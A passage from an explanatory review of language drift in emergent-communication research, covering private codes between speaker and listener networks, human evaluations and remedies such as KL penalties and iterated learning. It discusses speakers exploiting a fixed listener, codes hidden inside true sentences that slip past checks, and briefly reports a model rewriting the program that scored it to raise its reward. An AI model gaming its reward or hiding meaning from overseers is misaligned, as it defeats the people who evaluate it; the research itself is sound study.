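This also made the code worse. When Rita and colleagues restarted the listener after every update of the speaker and stopped its training before it overfitted, a fresh listener later scored 0.95 at recovering the attributes of new objects, compared with 0.58 after the usual joint training. Measures that needed less computation helped less. Weight decay on the listener gave 0.72, or 0.87 without layer normalisation, a common way of rescaling a network's internal signals. Restraining the speaker in similar ways brought no comparable improvement. In a game with photographs of faces and a hundredth of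 the usual training data, stopping the listener's training early raised the score from 0.39 to 0.69.

Co-adaptation can also help. Removing the co-adaptation term from the speaker's loss made its code generalise about 15 points worse, because the loss no longer favoured codes that were easy to learn. But a code can be easy to learn without being close to English. One that consistently swapped "red" and "blue" would still do well on all these tests, because the fresh listener learns from the speaker's own messages, unlike the held-out listeners in the shapes game, which had learned from captions.

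### Speakers that start from nothing

In most experiments with joint listeners, neither player starts out knowing a language. The results show what sort of code the reward produces without the influence of earlier meanings.

Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, varied the number of symbols in a question-and-answer game. The game has 64 objects, one for each combination of four colours, four shapes and four styles such as "dotted". The answerer sees the object. The questioner must report two of its attributes, say colour and shape, and the answerer doesn't know which two. They exchange two questions and two answers, each a single symbol. The players scored perfectly on their training objects in every condition, so the conditions differed only in scores on new objects.

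| Questioner's symbols | Answerer's symbols | Answerer remembers the first round | Both attributes right, new objects | At least one right, new objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | Yes | 25.6% | 79.5% |
| 3 | 12 | Yes | 38.5% | 88.4% |
| 3 | 4 | No | 74.4% | 94.9% |

Guessing would get both attributes right about 6% of the time. When each player had 64 symbols, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and sent a pair of symbols that identified the whole object. Both "14, 31" and "40, 1" stood for a filled red triangle. The players had in effect built a codebook with no entries for new objects. *Emergence of Compositional Language with Deep Generational Transmission* (2019) illustrates this kind of code with "1" for a solid purple square and "2" for a solid purple circle. The messages have nothing in common even though the objects differ only in shape.

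A surplus of symbols makes this more likely for at least two reasons. If the answer identifies the object, the question needn't mean anything, so the players have to settle only one convention instead of two. Codebooks also far outnumber systematic codes. There are 64!, or about 10⁸⁹, ways to assign 64 symbols to 64 objects. A systematic code needs a question for each attribute and an answer for each value, and with the same 64 symbols there are only about 10²⁷ such codes. Both kinds win every training game, so the reward doesn't favor systematic codes. Networks don't choose codes at random, though, so the ratio of these counts doesn't give the odds of learning a codebook.

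A smaller vocabulary did not solve the problem by itself. When the answerer had 12 symbols, one for each value of each attribute, the players still didn't use them that way. The questioner announced the task in the first round, and the answerer used its two symbols together as a single label for one of the 16 possible answers, so the second symbol meant nothing alone. Each symbol got a stable meaning only when Kottur and colleagues cut the answerer to four symbols and erased its memory between rounds. The questioner then used "X" to ask for the colour, and "1" in reply always meant blue.

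The last setting changed both the vocabulary and the memory, so the jump to 74.4% can't be attributed to either one alone. The test was also small. The percentages are consistent with 78 games, which would be 13 objects with six tasks each.

Other experiments also show that the reward doesn't encourage speakers to use fewer different symbols. *Internal and external pressures on language emergence* (2020) added a penalty for using many different symbols, and speakers reused symbols within a message 26% more, with no clear change in accuracy, though they could have done so without the penalty. But a larger vocabulary doesn't always change the code much. In the photograph game of *Interpretable agent communication from scratch* (2021), raising the number of available symbols from 512 to 4,096 had only mild effects, and the number speakers used levelled off at about 2,500.

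Even a code that looks meaningful may depend on properties of the input that a person would never notice. In *How agents see things*, Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018) repeated the 2016 photograph games, then tested the trained players on pairs of random noise patterns. Players that had trained on identical photographs succeeded on 95% of the pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. In a harder version, the two players had trained on different photographs of the same kinds of thing, which should have forced them to communicate about the kinds, but they still succeeded on 87%. When the researchers made the other noise pattern the target, the speaker's most likely symbol changed in more than 99% of pairs, so the players were probably comparing some low-level property of the two patterns.

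The players' internal descriptions of the photographs had also changed. These descriptions agreed closely between players (a correlation of 0.98) but much less with the image features the players had started from (0.33). The descriptions of two avocados had become dissimilar, while those of a cabin in a field and a telephone had become nearly identical. Bouchacourt and Baroni found the same patterns with vocabularies of 2 to 1,000 symbols. A symbol that seems to mean "living thing" may therefore stand for some visual property that tends to differ between animals and objects.

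### Codes that belong to one partner

With several speakers, researchers can test directly whether the speakers share a code. In *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*, Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues (2026) trained five speakers and five listeners together on photographs of faces, with ten images per game and one symbol per message. Two speakers used the same symbol for the same target 80.5% of the time when the vocabulary had 10 symbols, 18.5% with 100, and 6.1% with 500. Success in the game itself was higher with the larger vocabularies, at above 84%.

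The listeners had evidently learned several private codes at once. A large vocabulary makes this possible, presumably because speakers can use different symbols and seldom give the same symbol conflicting meanings. With only ten symbols, their codes would conflict more often, and each conflict would reduce the reward.

The effect disappeared when every player took both roles and listeners practised imitating the speakers they heard. Agreement then stayed above 81% for all vocabularies from 35 to 500 symbols, and the players settled on 31 to 35 symbols for nearly all their messages. When the roles stayed separate, imitation raised agreement only from 13.8% to 18.9%, so it was not the main cause. A player that will soon speak to others gains from copying what already works. The speakers in the shapes game never listen, so they have no such reason to copy.

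Two players that exchange roles can still misunderstand each other without noticing. In *Successful Misunderstandings*, Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues (2025) had simple learning programs play a signalling game. The sender sees the state of the world, the receiver acts, and neither observes what the other saw or did, only whether they won. All groups learned to win every time, but in some pairs the sender would have responded to its own signal with a different action from the one that won. These pairs still won because each player received signals only from the other, which had learned what signals to send it. However, they never learned to coordinate reliably with newcomers. Groups of at least three players who all played with one another avoided the problem.

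### A test with human listeners

Lazaridou and colleagues (2020) asked how much of a speaker's success with its partner carries over to people. They used pictures from Abstract Scenes, a set of 10,000 clip-art images of two children called Mike and Jenny, with about six human captions per picture. Each game had a target and one distractor, so a random guess is right half the time. The researchers made an easy set and a difficult set of 1,000 pairs each, based on how similar the two pictures in a pair were.

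English was good enough for the task. When a person chose the most helpful of the target's existing captions, another person found the right picture in 97% of difficult games, compared with 81% when the caption was picked at random. A speaker can therefore do better by taking the distractor into account.

The table gives success rates on the difficult pairs. The speaker that learned from reward alone had 100 arbitrary symbols and sent ten at a time. The others were based on a captioner, a network with a vocabulary of 2,685 words that had learned from the human captions to describe single pictures. All speakers except the captioner itself learned by REINFORCE from the choices of a joint listener. The fixed listener had learned from human captions and took no part in this training. People made 400 judgements for each speaker, so the standard error of their scores is about two points.

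| Speaker | Partner | Fixed listener | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only, 100 symbols | 0.98 | – | 0.50 |
| Captioner, no reward | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Captioner fine-tuned on reward | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Same, with a KL term | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Reward and captions together | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Product-of-experts reranker | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Noisy-channel reranker | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.86 |

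The reward-only speaker did best with its partner, but people did no better than chance with its messages, which is unsurprising because its symbols had never meant anything to them. The fine-tuned captioner is a better test of drift because its messages started out as English. Training raised its success with the partner by about 5 points but lowered its success with people by 16, so people did better with the original captioner, even though it ignored the distractor. Adding a KL term, which penalizes the speaker for departing from the original captioner, recovered fewer than half of the points lost with people.

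Continuing to practise captions during the game didn't help people either. The speaker that did this won 94% of games with its partner, but with people it scored 7 points below the captioner. Ranking these seven speakers by their partners' scores puts the one that did worst with people first and the one that did best with people fourth.

### Choosing among finished sentences

The two rerankers don't change the captioner's weights. For each target, the captioner writes 20 candidate sentences, and the reward trains only a small, separate network that chooses one. The candidates don't depend on the distractor, but this network also sees the distractor and can use it when choosing.

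The noisy-channel reranker scores a sentence s by

p(t | s, both images) × p(s | target image)

The left-hand factor is the speaker's own estimate of how likely a listener is to choose the target t after reading s. The right-hand factor is the probability the captioner assigned to s. Suppose both pictures show Jenny in a hat, and only the target's hat is funny. "Jenny is wearing a hat" might have a captioner probability of 0.3 and a listener probability of 0.5, for a score of 0.15. "Jenny is wearing a funny hat" might have probabilities of 0.2 and 0.9, and would win with a score of 0.18. A strange sentence with probabilities of 0.05 and 0.95 would score only about 0.05, despite having the highest listener probability.

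The other reranker, a product of experts, directly rates how well each sentence suits the pair of pictures. In the version shown in the table, the rating doesn't use the captioner's probability.

Reranking puts a hard limit on structural drift. A sentence must be among the 20 samples to be chosen, so it can't become more than 20 times as likely as it was under the captioner. "It is camping camping" had no realistic chance of being chosen. Fine-tuning, by contrast, can multiply the probability of a bad message without limit.

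Semantic drift can still happen, because the captioner makes mistakes and the reranker may favour them. For a picture with a tent on the ground, the product-of-experts speaker chose "the tent is in the tree". The captioner's weights hadn't changed, so the false sentence must have been among its samples. If the partner has come to associate "tree" with the ground in such pictures, the speaker is rewarded for choosing that sentence, and the word's meaning drifts even though the captioner stays the same.

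The rerankers worked much better with better candidates: when they chose among the human captions instead of the captioner's sentences, people succeeded 93% of the time with the product of experts and 88% with the noisy channel. But the method depends on a captioner that has seen the target. Lazaridou and colleagues expect it to work poorly with a general language model such as GPT-2, because its 20 samples might include nothing relevant to the picture.

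### What the automatic measures miss

Tests with people are slow, so the researchers also tried several measures that don't require participants. The first column below, log p(m), is the log probability of the message under a language model that isn't given the picture. The second, log p(m | i), uses a model that is given the target picture i. Overlap is the share of a message's words, or of its three-word sequences, that also occur in the human captions of the target. For all of these measures, lower values mean more drift.

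| Speaker | log p(m) | log p(m \| i) | Word overlap | Three-word overlap | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captioner | −8.6 | −7.7 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.78 |
| Fine-tuned on reward | −442.0 | −279.6 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.62 |
| Same, with a KL term | −11.8 | −10.8 | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.69 |
| Reward and captions together | −18.1 | −19.7 | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.71 |
| Product of experts | −10.2 | −8.8 | 0.71 | 0.24 | 0.81 |
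| Noisy channel | −10.0 | −8.6 | 0.76 | 0.30 | 0.86 |

Log p(m) is meant to detect structural drift, and it easily identifies the speaker that repeated "camping", but it can't detect a message that is fluent but false. It also falls when a speaker chooses unusual but helpful words, which may be why the noisy channel scores below the captioner despite doing better with people.

Log p(m | i) is meant to measure semantic drift, but broken grammar lowers it too. Subtracting the first column from the second gives a rough idea of how much the picture helps to predict the message. The difference is about +0.9 for the captioner, +1.4 for both rerankers, and −1.6 for the speaker that combined reward with captions, whose messages were less probable given the picture. The two columns come from different models, so this comparison is only suggestive. The product of experts averaged +1.4 but still wrongly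 put a tent in a tree.

Word overlap has the same weakness as token overlap in the shapes game. It scores the speaker that combined reward with captions higher than the captioner, although one of that speaker's messages was "mike is jenny on the the tent". Measuring overlap in three-word sequences reveals the broken grammar. Both measures penalise synonyms and true details that none of the captions mention.

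Low accuracy doesn't always indicate drift, either. The captioner, which had never received any reward from the game, wrongly captioned a picture "mike is wearing a hat".

All four measures also ignore the distractor, so they don't show whether a message distinguishes the two pictures. Lazaridou and colleagues measure pragmatic drift as the partner's success rate minus that of people. This gap is 0.20 for the fine-tuned speaker and −0.03 for the noisy channel. But a small gap doesn't prove that people and the partner interpret messages the same way. People understand plain English better than the trained listeners do (with random human captions, people scored 0.81 and the partner 0.74), and this advantage can offset a similar gain that the partner gets from private meanings.

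### True sentences with private meanings

To isolate pragmatic drift, the researchers let the product-of-experts speaker choose only among the human captions of the target, so every message was fluent English and true of the picture. They trained the speaker with a joint listener three times, using the reward to update more of the two networks each time.

| What the reward could change in the speaker's choice and the players' vision | Partner | People | Gap |
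|---|---|---|---|
| The reranker | 0.88 | 0.92 | −0.04 |
| The reranker and the speaker's image network | 0.92 | 0.90 | +0.02 |
| The reranker and both players' image networks | 0.96 | 0.88 | +0.08 |

As the speaker and listener got more freedom to adapt, the listener picked the right picture more often, while people given the same messages did so less often. In one game the speaker said "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures. A person could only guess, but the listener chose correctly. The speaker and listener may have been using the sentence to mean that Mike had a yellow hat, or that the target was the darker picture.

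Ordinary captions leave room for a code because the choice of caption carries information beyond what the caption says. Picking one of six sentences can convey up to log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits, and the listener needs only one bit to choose between two pictures. For instance, the pair could learn a code in which the speaker mentions Mike when the target is darker and Jenny when it is lighter, and checks for grammar and truth would not detect it.

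The gap probably overstates how much this happened. Both image networks had been trained on photographs, so further training on clip art may simply have helped the partner recognize the pictures, raising its score without any private meaning. The drop in people's scores from 0.92 to 0.88 is stronger evidence, because the partner's improved recognition can't explain it. But if these scores also rest on 400 judgements each, the drop is just under two standard errors. The hat example shows that a true sentence can work for the partner even when it is useless to a person. How often this happened is less certain, and people still understood most of the messages.

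### Training with a listener that cannot adapt

The researchers then trained four of the speakers again, this time with the fixed listener supplying the reward.

| Speaker | People, after joint training | People, after fixed training | Fixed listener, after joint training | Fixed listener, after fixed training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, with a KL term | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Reward and captions together | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
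| Product of experts | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| Noisy channel | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.88 |

Freezing the listener seems to have raised two of the speakers' scores with people by 5 or 6 points. The noisy channel speaker had little room to improve, and the speaker that combined reward with captions did slightly worse. Each of these changes is within about two standard errors, again assuming 400 judgements per score. Even with a fixed listener, the fine-tuned speaker scored below the plain captioner's 0.78, so the choice between fine-tuning the captioner and reranking its sentences mattered more than whether the listener could adapt.

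These speakers drifted far less than the large-vocabulary speaker in the shapes game, which also had a fixed listener. They had much less room to drift because their 2,685 words came from the same collection of captions the listener had learned from, and the speakers had learned to caption pictures before or during the game.

The fixed listener also became a less reliable measure of the speaker once it supplied the reward. When the listener had no part in training, the product-of-experts speaker scored 0.81 with both the listener and people. After the speaker had trained against the listener, its score rose by 12 points with the listener and 5 with people. For the speaker that combined reward with captions, the score rose by 9 points with the listener but fell by 3 with people. Freezing the listener keeps the two models from developing private meanings together, but the speaker can still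 learn the listener's particular weaknesses.

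## Methods that hold a speaker to its original language

A speaker can still exploit a frozen listener, so researchers have also tried to limit the speaker directly. They can remove words from its vocabulary, penalize it for using unusual ones, or keep retraining it on ordinary language.

### Removing words from the vocabulary

The bluntest remedy is to block every token the task doesn't need. The program sets the score of each unwanted token to minus infinity before turning scores into probabilities, so the speaker never produces that token and training can't make it more likely. The network doesn't have to change. One could restrict GPT-2 to the 15 words of the shapes game this way.

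Restricting the speaker to a list of allowed words requires knowing in advance which words the task needs. This is easy for coloured shapes but hard for photographs or conversation, where a list short enough to exclude nonsense would also exclude useful words such as "scarlet". If the listener's training captions are available, a program could build the list from every token that occurs often enough in them for the listener to have learned it. This would have removed "Pagan" and "Mix" from the shapes game, but the speaker would still be limited to the vocabulary of one narrow set of captions.

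Deleting tokens also doesn't prevent misuse of those that remain. Even the 15-token speaker had some habits that only its training listener could follow. Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021), in *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, restricted their speaker much further. Their networks played MiniRTS, a strategy game in which an instructor network gives orders such as "attack with dragon" and an executor network moves the units. The instructor could choose only among the 500 complete sentences that human players had used most often as orders, so structural drift was impossible. Yet when both networks learned from winning and losing, the executor often built a different unit from the one named in the order. The word "swordman" shifted more than most. Spearmen are slightly stronger in this game, so an executor that misread "swordman" as "spearman" won more often.

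### A price for unlikely words

A KL penalty leaves every token available but charges the speaker for moving away from its original probabilities. The reward for a message m becomes

R = log L(t | m) − β log( π(m) / π₀(m) )

where π(m) is the probability that the speaker now gives to the message, π₀(m) is the probability that the original model gives to it, and β sets the price. The average of the log ratio over the speaker's messages is the KL divergence from the original model. A speaker that hasn't changed pays nothing.

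In a game with three images, one-token messages and a weight β of 0.1, a token that moves the listener from chance to certainty raises log L by ln 3, or 1.10. If the speaker always sends this token, π is 1 and the penalty is −0.1 × ln π₀.

| Token | Probability in the original model | Cost | Gain minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A strange token | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.38 | −0.28 |
| A common but wrong word | 0.02 | 0.39 | +0.71 |
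| The right word | 0.30 | 0.12 | +0.98 |

The penalty on the strange token exceeds any reward the speaker could get by sending it, but sending the wrong word still brings a clear net gain. The penalty blocks nonsense far better than it blocks swapped meanings. It is weaker still against pragmatic drift, because a true and ordinary phrase such as "the red shape" incurs very little penalty, whatever the speaker and listener privately use it for.

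Nonsense is even less rewarding in longer messages, because ten strange tokens incur a penalty of 13.8, while the gain can't exceed 1.10 at any length. The penalty would help prevent the ten-token strings that could in principle lead every listener in an ensemble to choose the target.

The right word beats the wrong one in the table only because the listener responds equally well to both. The wrong word's penalty is 0.27 larger, so if the listener gives the target a 98% probability after hearing the wrong word, the speaker does better with that word whenever the right one would get the target less than about 75%. A listener trained jointly with the speaker can easily end up in this state. Once the pair has swapped "red" and "blue", swapping them back would slightly reduce the speaker's penalty, but the first time the speaker says "red" for a red circle, the listener picks something blue.

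One can also write down the best possible speaker under the penalty:

π*(m) ∝ π₀(m) × L(t | m)^(1/β)

With β at 0.1 the exponent is 10, so the odds of a message that makes the listener certain, relative to one that leaves it guessing, increase by a factor of 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. That isn't enough to make up for a prior of one in a million. Messages that work equally well keep their relative probabilities from the original model, so the penalty can't make a speaker more truthful than it was at the start.

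The weight has to be chosen carefully. At 0.01 the penalty for the strange token is only 0.14, and at 1 the penalty for even the right word is 1.20, which is more than the reward for using it. The penalty also depends on whether the original model receives the image. A captioner given a red circle will assign "blue" a low probability, perhaps 0.001, which raises the penalty for saying "blue" instead of "red" to 0.69. A language model that receives no image has no basis for giving "red" a higher probability than "blue". The speaker in the shapes game started with no language, so Wang and colleagues would have had to add a language model before using this method.

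This calculation fits the clip-art game, where a KL term restored most of the captioner's fluency but people still understood it less well than before fine-tuning.

A KL penalty worked less well for Lu and colleagues in the translation game. They penalised the speaker for departing from a language model trained on captions, with the same weight of 0.1, and both the German and the English came out worse than with no remedy. They blame the log π(m) term in the formula, which rewards the speaker for being unpredictable. When they dropped this term and kept only the reward for fluent English, the speaker did better than one trained without a remedy, though it still drifted.

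Swapping the two models changes the KL divergence. The penalty above averages over the speaker's messages, so it penalizes the speaker for saying things the original model wouldn't. The reverse version averages over human text and penalizes the speaker for giving that text a low probability, which amounts to ordinary supervised training. This version penalizes nonsense much less. Suppose a speaker behaves normally 90% of the time and otherwise sends a single token that the original model gave a probability of one in a million. The divergence is about 1.06 in the first version and about 0.11 in the reverse.

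### Practising on human examples during the game

Lowe, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *On the interaction between supervision and self-play in emergent communication*, studied this second approach and named it supervised self-play. It covers any training that combines the game with human examples, for instance by adding the two losses:

loss = game loss + α × loss on human examples

They compared several ways of dividing the time between the two. In one game, the speaker described objects with six properties in six words of an artificial language. In the other, the listener picked a photograph out of ten from an English description. The vocabulary for the photographs had only 100 words, so they discarded every caption in which more than 30% of the tokens were missing from it. They scored each method by how well the listener understood an expert speaker of the target language, so their results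 apply to speakers only indirectly.

Networks had to learn from human examples before playing the game. In a very small game with ten words for ten values of a single property, networks that played first invented a working code. Training on human examples then corrected only the words those examples covered, so different words ended up with the same meaning and the code stopped working. Networks that started with the examples kept those meanings and learned distinct words for the remaining values by playing.

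In the photograph game, training on examples first and then only on play did much worse than alternating between the two. After most rounds of play, the listener understood English less well than before, but after the next round of examples it understood English better than it ever had. Freezing the speaker during play helped a little. The differences between the alternating schedules were small, though, and Lowe and colleagues doubt that the same ranking would hold elsewhere.

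In the translation game, Lu and colleagues used the TED talks as the human examples, so the method needed no English captions. Their results depended heavily on α. Fluency is the negative log-likelihood of the English under a language model, so lower is better. The last column gives the image ranker's success rate with 20 photographs.

| Training | German | English | Fluency | Photograph found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
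| Original system | 15.68 | 29.39 | 2.49 | 21.9% |
| Game alone | 27.11 | 14.50 | 5.33 | 9.7% |
| Supervised self-play, α = 0.1 | 27.43 | 19.16 | 4.05 | 13.6% |
| Supervised self-play, α = 1 | 27.35 | 29.73 | 2.59 | 23.7% |
| Supervised self-play, α = 5 | 24.64 | 30.84 | 2.51 | 23.5% |
| Seeded iterated learning | 28.29 | 29.40 | 2.15 | 21.7% |

With a weight of 0.1, the English still deteriorated badly. With a weight of 5, the English was slightly better than the original system's, but the German score fell by almost 3 points. A weight of 1 gave nearly the best results in both languages and the image ranker's highest score, so the method seems to protect meaning as well as grammar.

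Supervised self-play does not guarantee that a speaker will keep to its original language, though. The clip-art speaker that practised captions during the game was also trained this way, and people understood it less well than the plain captioner.

### Copying, training and imitating

Seeded iterated learning, in the last row of the table, uses human examples only before the game begins. Lu and colleagues call the current speaker and listener the students, and each round has four steps:

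1. Copy the students. The copies are the teachers.
2. Train the teachers on the game, with no protection against drift.
3. Have the teacher speaker write messages, and train the student speaker to imitate them for a short time.
4. Let the student listener practise with the new student speaker.

Then the next round begins. In the translation game, the second step took 4,000 updates, the third 200 and the fourth 300.

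The idea comes from research on how languages change as each generation learns from the last. A learner that gets few examples picks up regular patterns more easily than exceptions. After a short period of play, most of the teacher's English still follows the old patterns and the changes are irregular, so a student with little time to imitate it should miss most of the changes. In the original theory, every student starts from nothing, which would let the language drift from English. Lu and colleagues instead continue training the previous student. They also tried restarting each student from the original model, but the German translations soon stopped improving.

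The first test of seeded iterated learning was a toy game with 3,125 objects. Each object has five properties with five possible values, and the correct language has one word for each of the 25 values. The networks learned the right words for only 10 objects, played the game with another 30, and were then tested on the rest. They started with about 65% of the words and 65% of the properties right. Playing the game raised both scores, even without a remedy for drift, but the properties improved more than the words, so the listener must have recovered some properties from wrong words. Seeded iterated learning had the highest scores on both measures. The drift was somewhat artificial, because networks given more than 10 labelled objects solved the game in the correct language without drifting.

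Three further results test whether imitation works as the theory suggests. In most rounds of the translation game, the student's English was more probable than its teacher's. When Lu and colleagues stopped the rounds partway through and continued ordinary training, the English deteriorated quickly while the German kept improving. In theory, longer imitation should also pass on more of the teacher's flaws. In the toy game, it did harm when the student copied the teacher's full probabilities, including those of words the teacher seldom chose, but not when the student copied only the teacher's most likely words.

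Seeded iterated learning had better translation scores than supervised self-play on German and fluency, and slightly worse ones on the photographs. Twenty-two people also compared pairs of English sentences. When they could see the French, they preferred seeded iterated learning to the original system 60% of the time, and they preferred supervised self-play to the original equally often. When they judged the English alone, they preferred the original system to seeded iterated learning 59% of the time. Neither preference between the original system and seeded iterated learning was statistically significant, but they don't support the fluency score, which put seeded iterated learning clearly ahead.

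Rare words remained a problem. The protected speaker wrote "a man that the datawall of the datad" for a man in a harness climbing a rock wall.

### Combining the two methods

The good score for supervised self-play comes from the point in training when the German was best. Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*, trained for longer and found that the English collapsed suddenly after about 150,000 updates. A larger α lowered the German score and delayed the collapse but did not prevent it.

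They traced it to a conflict between the two losses. For each loss, they computed the direction in which it would move the speaker's weights. Early in training, the two directions were roughly at right angles, so reducing one loss did little to increase the other. At about the time the English collapsed, the directions began to oppose each other, probably because word frequencies differ greatly between the talks and the captions. The experiment doesn't show that this conflict caused the collapse.

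Seeded iterated learning didn't collapse, but its speaker gave human translations a lower probability than the speaker from supervised self-play did, so its English, though regular, wasn't very close to what people write.

The combined method adds the human examples to the teacher's training, while the student still imitates the teacher. This way, no network has to learn from the game and imitate its teacher at the same time. The English score ended higher than with either method alone, the German was about as good, and the collapse did not occur. The speaker also gave human translations a higher probability than under plain seeded iterated learning, but a lower one than under supervised self-play. Mixing human examples into the student's training instead was unstable and needed a lot of tuning.

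### A second look at the translation game

In *Countering Language Drift with KL Regularization*, Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues (2022) repeated the translation game with better-trained starting systems and got quite different results. The table shows how much each score changed from that of the original system, which scored 32.6 for English and 18.0 for German.

| Training | English | German |
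|---|---|---|
| Listener only | 0 | +7.1 |
| Both, no remedy | −2.6 | +12.3 |
| With a language-model reward | −1.1 | +12.2 |
| Supervised self-play | +0.3 | +10.5 |
| Seeded iterated learning | −4.9 | +6.3 |
| KL penalty against a moving average | 0 | +11.8 |

Without any remedy, the English lost 2.6 points, compared with nearly 15 in the two earlier studies. Noukhovitch and colleagues think the difference is mainly due to when training stopped. In the earlier studies the German levelled off while the English kept getting worse, and they suspect that the extra updates only added drift. They chose learning rates so that every method reached its best combined score at around 40,000 updates. They also prepared the text and steadied REINFORCE differently, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from stopping in time. If they are right, stopping when the German stops improving would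 reduce drift without extra work.

The result for seeded iterated learning is more troubling, because researchers who worked with its inventors for many months could not get it to help. The method depends on students being better than their teachers, and in the researchers' version they weren't. The evidence for the method therefore comes from two papers by one group.

Their own method is a KL penalty with a different anchor. In place of the original model, it uses a running average of the speaker's own weights, which the program updates as

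average ← (1 − η) × speaker + η × average

Such a penalty depends on how fast the speaker changes rather than how far it has moved from its original language. If the weights move steadily in one direction, the average trails them by η/(1 − η) updates' worth of movement, or 99 updates if η is 0.99. A speaker that changes slowly enough incurs almost no penalty, however far from English it ends up, so the method doesn't protect against a slow, steady shift in meaning. It did keep the English intact over 40,000 updates, probably because much of the drift came from noisy updates that the average smoothed out.

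Elastic Reset, a method from 2023, regularly replaces the speaker with a running average of itself, then resets that average to the original model. Each reset undoes some of the speaker's recent changes, but the speaker recovers its reward quickly and drifts less over the same number of updates. The method had the best results on a small translation game of this kind. It also beat the alternatives at training a language model to write positive film reviews, and it improved a technical question-answering chatbot built on LLaMA-7B.

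Noukhovitch and colleagues also tested the listener for drift by scoring its German translations of English written by people. Listeners trained with an unprotected speaker did as well as those trained with the new method, and both did better than listeners trained with a frozen speaker. They conclude that a listener can learn a speaker's odd English without forgetting ordinary English. But their unprotected speaker had hardly drifted, so its listener had trained on nearly normal English. In MiniRTS, by contrast, the listener changed the meaning of "swordman".

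### One listener for several tasks

Jacob and colleagues tried to stop this by making one executor serve several instructors, each with a different version of the game. They first worked out the effect in a game with two messages, "push red" and "push blue". A triangle calls for the red button and a square for the blue one. Let a be the probability that the instructor sends the literally correct message, and e the probability that the executor obeys it literally. Training on the reward then changes them at these rates, up to a constant:

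change in a = e − ½

change in e = a − ½

Each player moves towards the literal meaning only if the other already follows it more than half the time. Let a and e be how often the speaker and the executor follow it. Adding the two players' rates of change shows that a + e − 1 grows in proportion to its own size, so the players end up with the literal meaning if a + e starts above 1 and with the reverse if it starts below 1. If e is 0.7 and a is 0.2, the executor will learn to press blue on "push red", even though it understood the words fairly well at the start.

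Now add a second game in which the triangle calls for blue and the square for red, with its own instructor and the same executor. Write a₁ and a₂ for the probabilities that the two instructors say "push red" when they see a triangle. The rates become

change in a₁ = e − ½

change in a₂ = ½ − e

change in e = a₁ − a₂

If the instructors start out identical, a habit that is wrong in one game is right in the other, so the two cancel and the executor doesn't change at first. As long as e is above one half, a₁ then rises and a₂ falls, which pushes e towards the literal meaning even if the instructors started badly. The proof assumes two exactly opposite games and players with one adjustable number each, so it shows how several tasks can help without showing that they usually will.

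Jacob and colleagues made new versions of MiniRTS by changing how well each unit fights against the others. They then paired executors with an instructor that was trained only to imitate human players and so used the words normally.

| Executor's training | Wins with its own instructor | Wins with the human-like instructor |
|---|---|---|
| Original game | 65.7% | 48.4% |
| Original game, three times as long | 86.9% | 59.2% |
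| Three versions of the game | 76.5% | 60.7% |

The last two executors had played the same total number of games, which makes them the fairest comparison. The one trained only on the original game won more often with its own instructor, but its win rate fell 28 points with the human-like instructor, while that of the executor with varied training fell 16. Part of each drop must come from the human-like instructor's weaker strategy. With instructors from three further versions of the game, the executor with varied training had a win rate 2 to 4 points higher than the one trained on a single version.

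They also counted how often each executor built something other than the unit named in the order. The shares of wrong builds for each unit added up to 2.98 after training on one game and 1.98 after training on three. If the count covered peasants and the five kinds of fighter, the executors built the wrong thing on average about half the time after training on one game and a third of the time after training on three. Training on several tasks evidently reduced semantic drift in MiniRTS, but much of the drift remained.

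### What became of these methods in language models

Reinforcement learning for chatbots uses similar methods. As Noukhovitch and colleagues point out, the researchers who trained GPT-3 on human feedback in 2022 also trained it on its original objective to keep its language consistent, which is supervised self-play on a much larger scale.

More recent work has loosened the KL penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tests a method that periodically replaces the reference model with the current one, so that the penalty starts again from zero. This is nearly the reverse of Elastic Reset, which moves the model back towards the start. If training reaches the best possible speaker in every round, the formula for that speaker shows what happens over i rounds:

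π*(m) ∝ π₀(m) × exp( i × R(m) / β )

where R(m) is the reward without the penalty. This is the same as keeping the original reference and dividing the weight by i. In practice the two were not equal. Lowering the weight step by step worked better than a fixed weight, and resetting the reference worked better still.

These comparisons concern reward, and a higher reward doesn't show that the text stayed normal. In the three-image example, the effective weight in the second round is 0.05. The penalty for the strange token is then 0.69, less than the 1.10 it can add to the reward, so a single reset is enough to make it worth using. Dropping the penalty altogether leaves nothing to offset that gain. The risk is probably greatest in the case Sullivan and Koller studied, where written reasoning receives no reward of its own.

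Keeping the penalty doesn't correct the reward either. *Controllable AI* (2026) makes this point about language models in general, and describes a coding task in which the model could rewrite the program that scored it. The model tried this at first and failed, then went back to solving the problems. It returned to rewriting the program once that raised its reward more than further improvement would. In a referential game, the listener does the scoring. A KL penalty can outweigh the reward for sending "Pagan Mix", but the listener remains just as confident about the phrase, and with a lower penalty weight the reward would outweigh the penalty again.

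## Vision-language models as speakers in referential games

Unlike the speakers and listeners in the shapes game, vision-language models have learned from so much text that they attach some meaning to nearly every token. Few tokens still have the untrained vectors that probably made the private code possible.

There should therefore be less semantic drift. A speaker that already has the word "red" doesn't need to stumble on a substitute, and a listener trained on text about pagans and invoices has less reason to treat either word as a sign of a red circle. Another model should also be a poorer test of any remaining drift, because models that learned from much of the same text may share habits that people lack. Both predictions follow from an explanation that nobody has tested directly. The experiment with CLIP counts against the first, because speakers still found nonsense that worked with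 it.

### A pretrained pair that invented a code

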